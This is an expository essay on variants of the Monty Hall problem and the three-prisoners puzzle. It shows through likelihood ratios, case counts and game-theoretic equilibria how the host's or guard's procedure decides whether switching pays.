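Suppose the contestant has picked door 1 and the host is equally likely to fall against door 2 or door 3, wherever the car is. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time and there is always a goat there, so h1 = 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he still opens door 3 half the time, because nothing steers him away from door 2. So h2 is also 1/2, and switching wins with probability

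h2 / (h1 + h2) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

Rosenthal takes it as given that the host fell against door 3 and asks only how likely a goat was to be there, so his likelihoods are 1 and 1. The ratio is the same, so the answer is too. A floor that slopes towards door 3 doesn't change the answer either. If the host falls that way nine times in ten wherever the car is, h1 and h2 are both 9/10 and switching still wins half the time. A standard host's preference for one door does matter, because it affects h1 and leaves h2 at 1. Naive conditioning gives the right answer for the falling host because h1 and h2 are equal.

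### Six hundred games

Take 600 games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 200 times.

| | Falling host | Standard host |
|---|---|---|
| Host shows a goat, and staying wins | 200 | 200 |
| Host shows a goat, and switching wins | 200 | 400 |
| Host shows the car | 200 | 0 |

The falling host shows a goat in 400 games, and switching wins 200 of them. He shows the car in the other 200 games, so a contestant who sees a goat can rule those out. In each of those games her first pick was wrong, and the standard host would have opened the other unchosen door, so switching would have won. The accident therefore removes half of the games that a switcher would have won with the standard host and none of the games that a stayer would have won.

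In *Monty Hall*, a thread on a physics forum, Jiggy-Ninja noticed the same thing after simulating 10,000 games in a spreadsheet. When the host opened one of the two unpicked doors at random, switching won half of the games left after discarding those in which the host revealed the car. When the host had to avoid the car, switching won two thirds of the games.

When the falling host shows a goat, the probability that the car is behind door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though he could not have opened door 1. This refutes a simple explanation of the standard answer that Fallis and Lewis found in an educational video and several books, which is that the contestant learns nothing about her own door when the host opens another, because he is not allowed to open hers. If the falling host had shown the car, the probability for door 1 would have dropped to 0. Since the weighted average over both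 results must equal the original 1/3, seeing a goat has to raise the probability, and 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Fallis and Lewis give an everyday parallel. Someone's keys are in his pockets, in his backpack or in the car, and he is too tired to search the car. If he doesn't find them in his pockets, the backpack and the car both become more likely, even though he was never going to search the car.

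The answer to vos Savant's illustration with a huge number of doors also changes if the host opens them by accident. A reply to Jiggy-Ninja gives the example of 100 doors and a host who falls against 98 of the 99 that the contestant did not pick, opening them. He exposes the car 98 times in 100. If he happens to reveal only goats, the car is equally likely to be behind the contestant's door or the other shut door, because nobody chose to leave that other door shut.

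### The host's state of mind

Many people find this hard to accept, including some who accept the standard answer. A contestant who has picked door 1 and sees a goat behind door 3 would see the same thing if the host had deliberately chosen a door with a goat. Jiggy-Ninja, whose own simulation had confirmed both answers, still could not see how the host's intentions could change the probabilities, and thought the idea sounded like mysticism about the power of the human mind.

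The host's knowledge and intentions can affect the answer only by changing what he would have done if the car had been somewhere else. If the car is behind door 2, a standard host is certain to open door 3, while a falling host does so only half the time. If we change what the host knows without changing these likelihoods, the answer stays the same.

Suppose, for example, that the host doesn't know where the car is, but the crew has locked the door that hides it. He tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3 and tries that door. If it is locked, he opens the other one. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3, either at once or after finding door 2 locked. So h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 1, and switching wins with probability 2/3, as with the standard host.

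Entropic Thoughts' *Intuiting Monty Hall* has a similar host, who picks a door blindly. If he is about to expose the prize, someone screams in his earpiece and he opens the other door. Here too, switching wins two times in three.

In both stories, the 2/3 probability of winning by switching applies to a contestant who sees only which door ends up open, not the failed attempt before it. If she watches the host try door 2 and find it locked, she knows that the car is there. If she sees door 3 open at the first try, switching wins only half the time, because he would have tried that door first half the time wherever the car was. In 600 games, the first door he tries opens in 400, and switching wins 200 of those. It is locked in the other 200, and switching wins all of them.

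Suppose the host knows where the car is but ignores that knowledge. He tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, and opens the chosen door even if that exposes the car and ends the game. He opens each door with probability 1/2 wherever the car is, so if a goat appears, switching wins half the time. The contestant then has no reason to switch, even if she is certain that the host knows where the car is.

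The likelihoods of the standard host can arise without a host. *Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019) describes three tennis players, two of them equally matched amateurs and one a professional who always beats either amateur. You guess blindly that A is the professional. B and C then play each other, and B wins. B had an even chance of winning if A is the professional, and was certain to win if B is. B is therefore twice as likely as A to be the professional, and A will beat B with probability 1/3. Nobody has to know who the professional is, because the professional cannot lose the match, much as the lock keeps the car hidden.

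### Did not show the car, or could not have

Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, objects that Monty Fall is logically the same game as the original, so switching should win with probability 2/3 there too. In Rosenthal's story, the host opens a door other than the contestant's and does not expose the car. Pynes takes this to mean that the host could not have exposed it.

But the story describes a single fall in which the host did not show the car, without saying that he could not have shown it. The words "just happens" make it fairly clear that Rosenthal meant a lucky accident.

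Pynes agrees that the answer would be 1/2 in Monty Fall*, a variant he devised in which the host accidentally pushes open "one of the doors" and might expose the prize. In his calculation, a goat appears with probability 1 if the contestant's first pick was right and 1/2 if it was wrong. These probabilities apply when the host falls against one of the two doors the contestant did not pick, so Pynes has in effect solved Rosenthal's problem and reached the same answer.

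He also claims that if the host has no chance of revealing the prize, the contestant should switch and will win two times in three. For the host with the locked doors, this is true only if he tries the other door when the first won't open. If the host gives up instead, he still never exposes the car, but when the car is behind door 2 he opens door 3 only if he happens to try it first, so h2 falls from 1 to 1/2. Switching then wins half the time when he does show a goat.

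### A gust of wind and an English philosopher

Levy (2007), in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities*, replaces the host with a random gust of wind. Just after the contestant picks door 1, the gust blows open door 3, and there is nothing behind it. The wind could as easily have opened door 1 or door 2. Levy concludes that doors 1 and 2 now each have a 1/2 probability of hiding the car.

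He supports this by changing when and how the contestant chooses. If the gust had come before she picked a door, the two remaining doors would obviously be equally likely. If she had picked door 1 only in her head, the wind would have behaved the same way, and she might just as well have picked door 2. Saying her choice aloud doesn't affect the wind either. The argument is good because a pick that has no effect on which door opens cannot make one remaining door more likely than the other to hide the car.

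Levy also says that the host's "psychological state does matter". On his account, door 2 rises to 2/3 only if the host deliberately opens door 3 because it is one of the two doors that the contestant did not pick. But a deliberate choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose that picking a door bolts it, the car's weight holds its door shut, and the wind always opens exactly one of the doors that can still move, with equal chances if there are two. Then h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 1, as with the standard host, so door 2 rises to 2/3 although nobody chose which door to open. The knowing host who tosses a coin does deliberately keep to the two unpicked doors, but door 2 only reaches 1/2.

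The coin-tossing host also shows that Levy's main argument for switching in the original game is incomplete, because it needs the further fact that the host avoids the car. Levy reasons that if the host left door 1 shut just because the contestant had picked it, the contestant has learned nothing about door 1, so its probability stays at 1/3. The coin-tossing host leaves door 1 shut for the same reason, yet its probability rises to 1/2.

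An informant can know everything and still be no more helpful than a door opened at random. Mueser and Granberg imagine a traveller at a fork with three roads, one of which leads to Bath. An English philosopher writes the destination of each road on a separate piece of paper. The traveller chooses road 1, then draws one of the papers at random and learns that road 3 does not go to Bath. Should she switch to road 2?

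She had one chance in three of drawing the paper for road 3, whichever road leads to Bath. The likelihoods for roads 1 and 2 are therefore 1/3 each, and the two roads remain equally likely. Out of 900 such travellers, 300 draw the paper for road 3. Road 3 leads to Bath for 100 of them, and for the other 200 the road to Bath is equally often road 1 or road 2. Neither the philosopher's knowledge of all three destinations nor her first choice affects which paper she draws, and she could have drawn the one for road 1.

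Mueser and Granberg add that the answer would be the same if she could draw only from the papers for the two roads she had not chosen. Each likelihood would then be 1/2, which is Monty Fall with roads for doors. They also point out that if she had even a slight reason to prefer road 1 at the start, she should keep to it, because a random draw leaves the odds between roads 1 and 2 where they were. (When they gave students a game with a host who opens any of the three doors at random, few seemed to distinguish it from the standard one.)

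Switching also gives no advantage if the host avoids the car but may open the contestant's door. Say the contestant picks door 1, and the host reveals one of the two goats at random, even if it is behind that door. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he also opens door 3 half the time, because he could open door 1 instead. Switching helps in the standard game because the host has to avoid both the car and the contestant's door.

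### Two contestants with different doors

Suppose Ann picks door 1 and Bob picks door 2. The host then opens door 3, revealing a goat. Ann remembers the standard answer and wants Bob's door, which she thinks has a 2/3 probability of hiding the car. Bob wants hers for the same reason. They can't both be right, because the probabilities of the two doors must add up to 1.

The philosopher Peter Baumann used a game of this kind in 2005 to argue that probabilities make no sense when applied to a single game. Baumann (2008) restates the rules in *Single-case Probabilities and the Case of Monty Hall*. Two players each pick a door without knowing the other's choice. If they pick the same door, the host behaves as usual. If they pick different doors, he opens the third, even if the prize is behind it, and in that case both players can have the full prize.

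When Ann and Bob hold doors 1 and 2 and everyone knows who holds which, the host can open only door 3, so he is no longer following the standard procedure. He opens it whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so both likelihoods are 1 and each of those doors has a probability of 1/2. In 600 such games, he exposes the car in 200, and the other 400 divide evenly between Ann and Bob. These counts are the same as for the falling host, even though this host may know where the car is.

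Only h1 has changed from the standard game. Bob's pick stops the host from opening door 2 when the car is behind door 1, which raises h1 from 1/2 to 1. Bradley and Fitelson (2003), in *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, identify the same exception for a single contestant. If the car is equally likely to start behind any door and the host has to show a goat, switching is better unless he was certain to open that particular door when her first pick was right.

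Levy also answers 1/2, but for a different reason. He says that door 3 might have opened because it is in the pair Ann did not pick or, just as easily, because it is in the pair Bob did not pick, so its opening does not favor either remaining door. Baumann objects that the host opened door 3 because neither player had picked it. Baumann is right, but his point supports Levy's answer better than Levy's own reason does, because it makes the two likelihoods equal.

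Levy's answer is still wrong for Baumann's game, in which the picks are private. Sprenger (2010), in *Probability, rational single-case decisions and the Monty Hall Problem*, points out that Ann has to consider that Bob may also have picked door 1. If he did, the host could have opened either door 2 or door 3 when the car was behind door 1, as in the standard game, and switching wins with probability 2/3. If Bob picked door 2, switching wins with probability 1/2. Ann doesn't know which door Bob picked, so she should switch.

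We can find Ann's exact chance by considering 180 games in which she picks door 1 and each of the nine combinations of Bob's pick and the car's position occurs 20 times. The host opens door 3 and shows a goat in 70 of them.

| Bob's pick | Car behind door 1 | Car behind door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Door 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 |

The car is behind door 2 in 40 of the 70, so switching wins with probability 4/7. Baumann reached the same figure by counting cases. Sprenger doubts it because an empty door is evidence that the players picked the same door, which he thinks makes Baumann's remaining cases unequal. The empty door does raise the probability that they picked the same door, from 1/3 to 30/70, or 3/7, but the count already takes this into account and still gives 4/7.

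Baumann also gives chances of 6/9 for switching and 5/9 for sticking. These are the chances that each strategy wins, not the probabilities that the car is behind a particular door. They add up to more than 1 because both strategies in Baumann's game tell the player to take the prize if the host exposes it, so both win in those cases. Levy had thought the total was simply a mistake in the table.

If Ann has door 1 and Bob has door 2, Ann gives door 2 a probability of 4/7, while Bob gives it 3/7. Baumann thinks this disagreement is absurd because the two players share all the relevant information. Only Ann knows that she picked door 1, and only Bob knows that he picked door 2, but Baumann argues that this is irrelevant, since both could forget their numbers and still tell the host that they wanted to switch.

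Sprenger replies that a player doesn't need the number to give that instruction, but does need it to judge the probability of door 2. We can check this by imagining that Ann forgets whether she picked door 1 or door 2. She can still say that the door she didn't pick has a probability of 4/7, but she no longer knows which door that is. Her probability for door 2 therefore drops to 1/2, which shows that the number she forgot was relevant.

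Baumann grants in an endnote that it matters whether the other player has picked the same door or a different one. Ann and Bob don't know which is true of them. Each sees an advantage in switching only because they might hold the same door, in which case they would win or lose together. Once they tell each other their picks, they can rule this out. Both then give each door a probability of 1/2, and neither has any reason to swap.

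## A host who may decide not to open a door

The *Parade* question does not require the host to open another door. Suppose he can either leave the contestant with whatever is behind door 1 or open another door, always showing a goat, and offer a switch. The offer may then be evidence about whether her first pick was the car, because he may be more likely to make it when she is right, or when she is wrong.

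A hostile host makes the offer only when the contestant has picked the car. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 2 or door 3 at random, so h1 = 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he opens no door, so h2 = 0. Switching wins with probability 0 / (1/2 + 0) = 0. Gardner had this host in mind when he told Tierney that the chance of winning by switching "could be as low as zero".

A helpful host offers a switch only when the contestant's first pick is wrong. Then h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, and switching always wins.

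Both hosts know where the car is and never reveal it, as vos Savant's answer in *Parade* required. The contestant sees the same thing when either host opens door 3 to show a goat, so to work out the probabilities she also needs to know when the host would have left all the doors closed.

### How often the host makes the offer

Between these extremes, suppose the host always makes the offer when the contestant is right, and makes it with probability r when she is wrong. He still picks at random between two goats, so h1 = 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he opens door 3 with probability r, so h2 = r. Switching wins with probability

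r / (1/2 + r) = 2r / (1 + 2r).

When r = 1/2, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2 after the host opens door 3. Suppose the car is behind each door in 100 of 300 games. The host opens door 3 in 50 of the games where the car is behind door 1 and in 50 of those where it is behind door 2. Naive conditioning therefore gives the right answer for this host.

| r | How often he makes the offer | Switching wins, once he has made it | Share of all games won by always accepting |
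|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last column shows how the short argument changes. The contestant's first pick is still wrong two times in three, but she can turn a wrong pick into a win only if the host lets her switch. Always accepting the offer therefore wins 2r/3 of all games, while always staying wins 1/3. If r is below 1, a contestant who gets no offer knows she has a goat but cannot switch.

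The host might also skip some offers when she is right. If he makes the offer with probability s in that case, then h1 = s/2, and switching wins with probability

2r / (s + 2r).

Switching is better than staying if r is more than half of s. A host who tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to make an offer has r = s = 1/2, and switching wins two times in three, as with the standard host. His freedom to decline changes these odds only if how often he declines depends on whether she is right.

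A real host would have reasons not to open another door. In *Don’t Switch! Why Mathematicians’ Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong*, published by Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Clive Rix points out that the host has to finish on time, entertain the audience, and avoid giving away too many cars. He might simply open the contestant's own door when time is short, or when she has picked a goat and several people have recently won.

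A host who is short of time may cut the offer whether the contestant is right or wrong, which leaves the answer at 2/3. A host who is trying to save cars cuts it when she is wrong, which lowers r. Rix advises switching unless you think the host is trying to con you. That is a reasonable rough rule, but switching can be a mistake even if the host isn't a complete swindler. If he always makes the offer to contestants who are right, staying is better when he withholds it from more than half of those who are wrong.

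Rix also doubts that ordinary probability theory applies to a host who acts on his own objectives, since the host is not "a coin to be tossed". Game theory was designed for this situation, and the contestant can use it to decide what to do without first assigning probabilities to the host's choices.

### What the contestant can guarantee

Suppose the host wants to keep the car as much as the contestant wants to win it. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such game with finitely many strategies has a value if both sides may choose at random. Here the value is the chance of winning that the contestant can guarantee herself and that the host can stop her from exceeding.

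Gill finds that the value of the game is 2/3 when the host must open another door and show a goat. A contestant who picks her first door at random and then switches wins whenever that door hides a goat, so her chance is 2/3 whatever the host does. The host can hold her to 2/3 by hiding the car at random and choosing at random between two goats, because no strategy then beats always switching.

The host has other strategies that do equally well. *The Monty Hall Problem in the Game Theory Class* (2011) shows that he can hide the car at random and always open the higher-numbered door when he has a choice, because favoring one goat door over the other leaves the contestant's overall chance of winning at 2/3.

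If the host may decline to open a door, the value of the game falls to 1/3. The contestant can guarantee a 1/3 chance of winning by picking a door at random and keeping it. The host can prevent her from doing better by hiding the car at random and never opening another door, because she then gets no second choice.

| Contestant's strategy, after a random first pick | Guaranteed chance if the host must open a door | Guaranteed chance if he may decline |
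|---|---|---|
| Always switch when possible | 2/3 | 0 |
| Always stay | 1/3 | 1/3 |

So if the host may decline to open a door, the chance of winning that a careful contestant can guarantee is halved, and always switching, otherwise the best strategy, no longer guarantees any chance at all. Gardner suggested to Tierney that the host could remove the ambiguity by promising in advance to open another door and offer a switch, though a host who wanted to keep the car would be foolish to promise this.

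### Why the contestant never switches

Mueser and Granberg work out in an appendix how two such opponents would play. They look for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The car is equally likely to be behind each door, the contestant starts with door 1, and the host may open any door or none. In every equilibrium they find, she keeps door 1 when he shows her a goat behind another door.

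To see why, suppose she sometimes switches after an offer. The host then does best to make the offer whenever she has the car, since she might give it up, and never when she has a goat, since the offer could only help her. But if he does that, every offer means she has the car, and she should stay. So a strategy that includes switching cannot be part of an equilibrium.

If she never switches, she wins one game in three whatever the host does, so he has no reason to prefer one pattern of offers to another. But if he opened door 3 more often when the car was behind door 2 than when it was behind door 1 (h2 > h1), she would gain by switching when she saw it open. Equilibrium therefore requires h2 to be no larger than h1, and the same must hold for the corresponding probabilities of opening door 2.

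If the host always makes the offer when the contestant is right, this means that r is at most 1/2. The hostile host meets this condition, as does Mueser and Granberg's example of a host with r = 1/2. With r = 1/2, the contestant would do equally well by switching, but she must stay for the equilibrium to hold. If she switched even occasionally, the host would gain by making fewer offers to contestants who were wrong.

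The standard host has h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 1, which do not satisfy the condition. A host who was free to choose and wanted to keep the car would have no reason to commit to the standard procedure if contestants knew how to respond to it.

Mueser and Granberg also consider a host who wants the contestant to win but may not reveal the car. There are many equilibria in which she always wins, because the host can use his action as a code for where the car is. In the natural one, he follows the helpful host's procedure and offers a switch only when she is wrong. They could also use a code in which he opens door 2 if the car is behind door 1, door 3 if it is behind door 2, and door 1 if it is behind door 3. She would then have to stay when he opened door 2 and switch when he opened either of the others. Mueser and Granberg think such codes are unnatural when she can't tell the doors apart, which seems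 right for two people who haven't agreed on a code beforehand. Still, the example shows that switching isn't always correct, even when the host wants her to win.

### A host who likes making the offer

Whitmeyer (2017), in *The Monty Hall Problem as a Bayesian Game*, adds the assumption that the host likes to offer a switch because the audience enjoys the tension. The unfriendly host gains 1 point if the contestant ends up with a goat, loses 1 if she wins the car, and gains another 1 for making the offer.

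When the contestant has the car, the host always makes the offer, since he gets the extra point and she might switch to a goat. When she has a goat, making no offer gives him 1 point for certain. Making the offer gives him 2 points if she stays and 0 if she switches, so it is worth the risk only if she switches less than half the time.

In the only equilibrium, she switches half the time, and he makes the offer with probability 1/2 when her first choice is wrong. This is the host with r = 1/2, so after an offer she is equally likely to win by switching or staying. Always switching is not an equilibrium, because he would then make the offer only when she had the car, and she should stay. Always staying is not one either, because he would then make the offer in every game to collect the extra point, and switching would win two times in three.

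This result differs from Mueser and Granberg's, in which she never switches, because the hosts value the drama differently. In Whitmeyer's game, the host's extra point for drama is half the 2-point difference between losing the car and keeping it, and she switches half the time. If the drama were worth 0.2 points, by the same calculation she would switch one time in ten, and r would still be 1/2. Her rate of switching falls to zero as the value of the drama does. In both games she wins the car one time in three overall.

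Whitmeyer points out that most people who hear the puzzle say the odds are even. His model can justify that answer for someone who thinks the host wants to keep the car and may choose not to open a door, but not for someone who knows the host must open one.

### Hall's show and his dining table

Accounts of *Let's Make a Deal* differ on whether contestants were offered a switch, but in all of them a contestant could not count on the offer. Hall ruled out any exchange in his 1975 letter to Selvin, while Tierney reported only that offers to switch were unusual. Mueser and Granberg say that contestants were sometimes given the opportunity, while Rix says that the game in the puzzle never appeared on the show. Hall's letter is the most direct evidence, but he was answering Selvin's version with boxes, and the show had many kinds of deal.

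Hall offered contestants money to give up their doors. He told Tierney that after he showed them an empty door, they thought their chance had risen to one in two and "hated to give up the door no matter how much money I offered". He called this the Henry James treatment, after *The Turn of the Screw*.

The mistake could be expensive. Suppose the car is worth $15,000. Hall always opens an empty door and offers the contestant $6,000 for her own door, whether or not it hides the car. Her door still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, so it is worth $5,000 on average and she should sell, at least if she cares only about the average. If she believes the chance is one in two, she will value the door at $7,500 and refuse.

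When Tierney visited him in July 1991, Hall set up three miniature cardboard doors on his dining table. He used an ignition key to represent the car, and a package of raisins and a roll of Life Savers to represent the goats. He played the standard host for twenty rounds, reread vos Savant's column, and suggested ten more.

Tierney began by picking door 1. Hall opened it at once and told him he had won a goat. When Tierney protested that he had not had a chance to switch, Hall answered, "Where does it say I have to let you switch every time?" Mueser and Granberg's unfriendly host never opens the contestant's own door when it hides a goat, because their rules would let her switch afterwards. Hall ended the game there, so opening Tierney's door had the same effect as not offering him a switch.

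In the next round, Tierney picked door 1 again and Hall opened door 3 to show a goat. Tierney was about to switch to door 2 when Hall offered him $3,000 not to. Hall raised the offer in steps to $5,000, but Tierney switched anyway and got a goat. Hall explained that the higher offers had made Tierney think the car was behind door 2, when Hall knew it was behind door 1.

Hall won the remaining eight rounds too. He opened Tierney's first pick and ended the game whenever that pick was wrong, and let him switch whenever it was right. This is the hostile host's procedure, so Tierney could have won a car only by staying.

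Hall presented the demonstration as proof that psychology matters as well as probability. But Tierney was about to switch before he saw any money, so the bids did not cause that loss. Hall could have won every round against anyone who always followed vos Savant's advice, without any persuasion, by choosing when to offer the switch.

Hall agreed that a contestant should switch if the host always has to open a door and make the offer. But he warned that "if he has the choice whether to allow a switch or not, beware." Finally, he said that anyone who could get him to offer $5,000 not to open the door should take the money and go home. In the second round, a contestant who had worked out what Hall was doing could have done better by keeping door 1, where the car was.

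## A guard who names one of the condemned prisoners

In the usual solution to the three-prisoners puzzle, the guard follows rules as strict as the standard host's. He always answers A's question, tells the truth and never names A. If A has the pardon, B and C are both condemned, and the guard tosses a coin to decide which of them to name. In Gardner's version, prisoner A gives the warden these same instructions.

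If A has the pardon, the guard says "B will be executed" half the time, so gA = 1/2. If C has the pardon, the guard can name neither C, who will live, nor A, so he has to name B, and gC = 1. The governor chose at random, so the priors are equal and A's chance of having the pardon is

gA / (gA + gC) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

A's chance is still 1/3, while C's has risen from 1/3 to 2/3. The guard names B in 300 out of 600 such cases. C has the pardon in 200 of those 300, and A has it in the other 100. If A repeats the whole conversation to C, C should arrive at the same two probabilities, because he then knows everything A knows.

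In Mosteller's version, the parole board will release two of three prisoners. If prisoner A asks a fair warder which other man will go free and is told B, A's chance of release is still 2/3. A was afraid to ask because he thought the answer would lower his chance to 1/2.

### The imagined guard

A's reasoning would raise his chance to 1/2 whichever name he heard, so he could raise it just by imagining the conversation. B and C could do the same. All three would then have a 1/2 chance of getting the only pardon, and their chances would add up to 3/2.

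Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, bases an argument of this kind on a general principle. Someone's degree of belief in a claim should lie between the degree he would hold if he learned that some other statement was true and the degree he would hold if he learned that it was false. In Pearl's version of the puzzle, only one prisoner is guilty, and A's chance of being guilty is 1/3. Pearl was criticizing Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns probabilities to sets of possibilities and has an updating rule that changes the 1/3 to 1/2 whichever answer the jailer gives. A prisoner who followed the rule might wait patiently for the verdict, then question the jailer and try to escape whatever the answer.

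Such a prisoner could also agree to trades that are certain to lose him money. In the pardon version, suppose A owns a ticket that pays $60 if he has the pardon. He values it at $20 before the guard answers and at $30 afterwards. A trader could buy the ticket from him for $21, wait for the answer and sell it back for $29, making $8 whichever name the guard gives.

Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, call A's reasoning a "proof by cases". The reasoning fails because the cases overlap. Out of 600 cases, B is condemned in 400 and C in 400, and A has the pardon in 200 of each. Each half of the proof is correct, but those 200 cases are the same in both. The guard's answers don't overlap, because he gives only one name. He names B in 300 cases and C in the other 300, and A has the pardon in 100 of each.

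The imagined guard shows that A's chance cannot be 1/2 after both names, but not that it must be 1/3 after each. Suppose the guard names B whenever he truthfully can. A's chance is then 1/2 if A hears "B" and 0 if A hears "C". A hears "B" two times in three, so the average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as his chance before the guard spoke. A prisoner who knew this about his guard would be right to feel more hopeful on hearing B's name.

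### What the guard was answering

The same four words, "B will be executed", can leave A with different chances, depending on the question.

| What led to "B will be executed" | gA | gC | A's chance of pardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asked for the name of another condemned man | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Someone asked, "Will B be executed?" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Someone asked for the name of any condemned man | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
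| C asked for the name of another condemned man | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In every row the guard is truthful and chooses at random if he has a choice of names.

If someone asks the guard whether B will be executed, he must say yes if either A or C has the pardon. His answer rules out a pardon for B without changing the relative odds of A and C, so naive conditioning is correct.

If C asks for a name other than his own, A and C swap probabilities. The guard may not name C, so he has to name B if A has the pardon. If C has the pardon, the guard tosses a coin between A and B. If he names B, A's chance doubles to 2/3, because the guard could have named A but didn't. Pickering and Xu (2008), in *The Three Prisoners Problem Revisited*, point out that the result depends on who asks. In their version, one prisoner will die and two will go free, and each prisoner who asks for the name of another man who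 will live still gives himself a 1/3 chance of dying.

In the third row, the guard could have named A. Asked for the name of any condemned man, this guard picks at random between the two who will die, so he names B half the time whether A or C has the pardon. A had a one in three chance of hearing his own name. When he hears B's instead, his chance of having the pardon rises to 1/2, and he has good reason to be relieved. He has no such reason with the standard guard, who would never have named him. Terao (2024), in *Why the Problem of Three Prisoners Is Difficult*, explains to students that A limits his question to B and C so that he won't hear that he is going to die. That limit also keeps his chance at 1/3 when the guard is fair.

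A's chance also rises to 1/2 if the guard tosses a coin to choose between B and C and then reports that man's fate. He might have said "B has the pardon", just as the falling host might have shown the car. Out of 600 cases, he announces in 200 that B will be executed. A has the pardon in 100 of those 200, and C has it in the other 100.

Judea Pearl used the puzzle in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* to show that a belief must depend on the query as well as on the answer. As Neufeld and Finnestad explain, he separates the fact that B will not go free from the guard's report of it. If A has the pardon, B is certain not to go free, but the probability that the guard names B is only 1/2, because he could name C instead. Conditioning on the fact gives A a 1/2 chance of being pardoned, while conditioning on the report gives 1/3.

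A second answer can change the probabilities even if it repeats the first. Suppose A asks for another condemned man's name and the guard says "B". Then C asks the same question, and the guard says "B" again. Someone who heard only the first conversation would give A a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 2/3. After the second, the likelihood of both answers is 1/2 × 1 if A has the pardon and 1 × 1/2 if C has it, so each man's chance is 1/2. Pickering and Xu point out that a truthful answer can make an observer's estimate less precise in this way. If B had asked instead of C and the guard had said "A", the observer would have known that C had the pardon.

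If the warden tells A, unasked, that B will die, A should raise his chance to 1/2 only if the warden was as likely to volunteer B's name with A pardoned as with C pardoned. Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler (2006), in *Unpredictability, Probability Updating and the Three Prisoners Paradox*, argue that A is right to raise it to 1/2 when the news is unexpected, but A's surprise is not enough to justify this. Suppose the warden goes to every cell in the evening and tells each man the name of another who will die, tossing a coin if he has a choice. A didn't know about these visits and is astonished. Once he learns how they work, he should put his chance at 1/3, as if he had asked.

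### A's promise that the name will tell him nothing

In most versions, A persuades the guard by arguing that at least one of B and C is certain to die, so naming one who will die reveals nothing about A's fate. Many people who answer 1/3 accept this argument and think A's only mistake is forgetting it when he hears the name.

The argument fails if the guard favours one name. Suppose he still has to name B when C has the pardon, but names B with probability gA when A has it. Then gC = 1, and A's chance after hearing "B" is

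gA / (1 + gA).

The formula matches the one for a host who prefers one door, and the argument fails for the same reason: A knew he would hear a name, but not which one. His chance of being pardoned can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and it equals 1/3 only if gA = 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern give the extreme example of a jailer who says "C" only when he has to. If A hears "C" from this jailer, he can be sure that B has the pardon, because if A had been pardoned, the jailer would have said "B".

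The statistician Dennis Lindley worked out the same formula in his textbook *Making Decisions*, where the prisoners are Alan, Bernard and Charles. *個人的確率に関するリンドレー氏のパズルについて* (園 and 葛西, 1989), a paper about Lindley's puzzle, reprints his discussion. Lindley says that after hearing Bernard's name, Alan can put his own chance of going free at either 1/3 or 1/2 and be coherent, meaning consistent with the laws of probability. If he says 1/3, he must think that the jailer would have been equally likely to name Bernard or Charles if Alan was going free. If he says 1/2, he must think that the jailer would have been certain to name Bernard in that case.

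Lindley uses this to show how to check one probability against another. Alan's 1/3 before the answer and 1/2 after it both look reasonable, but together they commit him to believing that the jailer would always choose Bernard. Most people would not believe that, so he should revise one of the two probabilities. If Alan would have answered 1/2 after either name, he would need the jailer to be certain to name Bernard and also certain to name Charles, which is impossible.

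Loschi and colleagues are more lenient, concluding that we cannot call A mistaken for answering 1/2 because we don't know what he thought about the warden. This would be a fair defence of a prisoner who had noticed that the warden liked to name B. But the prisoner in the usual story answers 1/2 only because two men are left, which would be equally true if the warden had named C.

園 and 葛西 doubt that any prisoner could work out gA. He would have to imagine that he had the pardon and then guess how the guard would choose, when the guard might be swayed by the sound of a name or by something A once said about B. They think he could more easily judge how likely the guard is to say "B" overall. He could bet on that and learn the result at once. With pC as the prior for C, they rewrite A's chance after hearing "B" as

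1 − pC / (overall probability that the guard says "B").

If A thinks the guard is equally likely to say "B" or "C", the result is 1 − (1/3) / (1/2) = 1/3. This version may suit a real prisoner better, but it needs the same information, because once A has set the three priors, each value of gA corresponds to one overall probability that the guard says "B", and choosing either number fixes the other. With equal priors, the overall probability must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, because the guard must say "B" if C has the pardon and cannot say it if B has.

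### Unequal chances of a pardon

A fair guard's answer can also change A's chance if the governor did not give the three men equal chances. 園 and 葛西 find equal chances hard to believe outside a lottery, since real prisoners have different histories and committed different crimes.

The psychologists Shinsuke Shimojo and Shin'ichi Ichikawa devised a version in which A and B each start with a 1/4 chance of going free and C starts with a 1/2 chance. Terao gives the full wording, in which the guard does not lie and is equally likely to name B or C if both will be executed. A asks his usual question, and the guard says that B will be executed.

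The product of prior and likelihood is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 for A and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for C. A's chance is therefore

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5.

A's chance has fallen from 1/4 to 1/5, even though one of his rivals has been ruled out. We can check this by counting 800 cases.

| Who goes free | Cases | Guard names B | Guard names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 400 | 400 | 0 |

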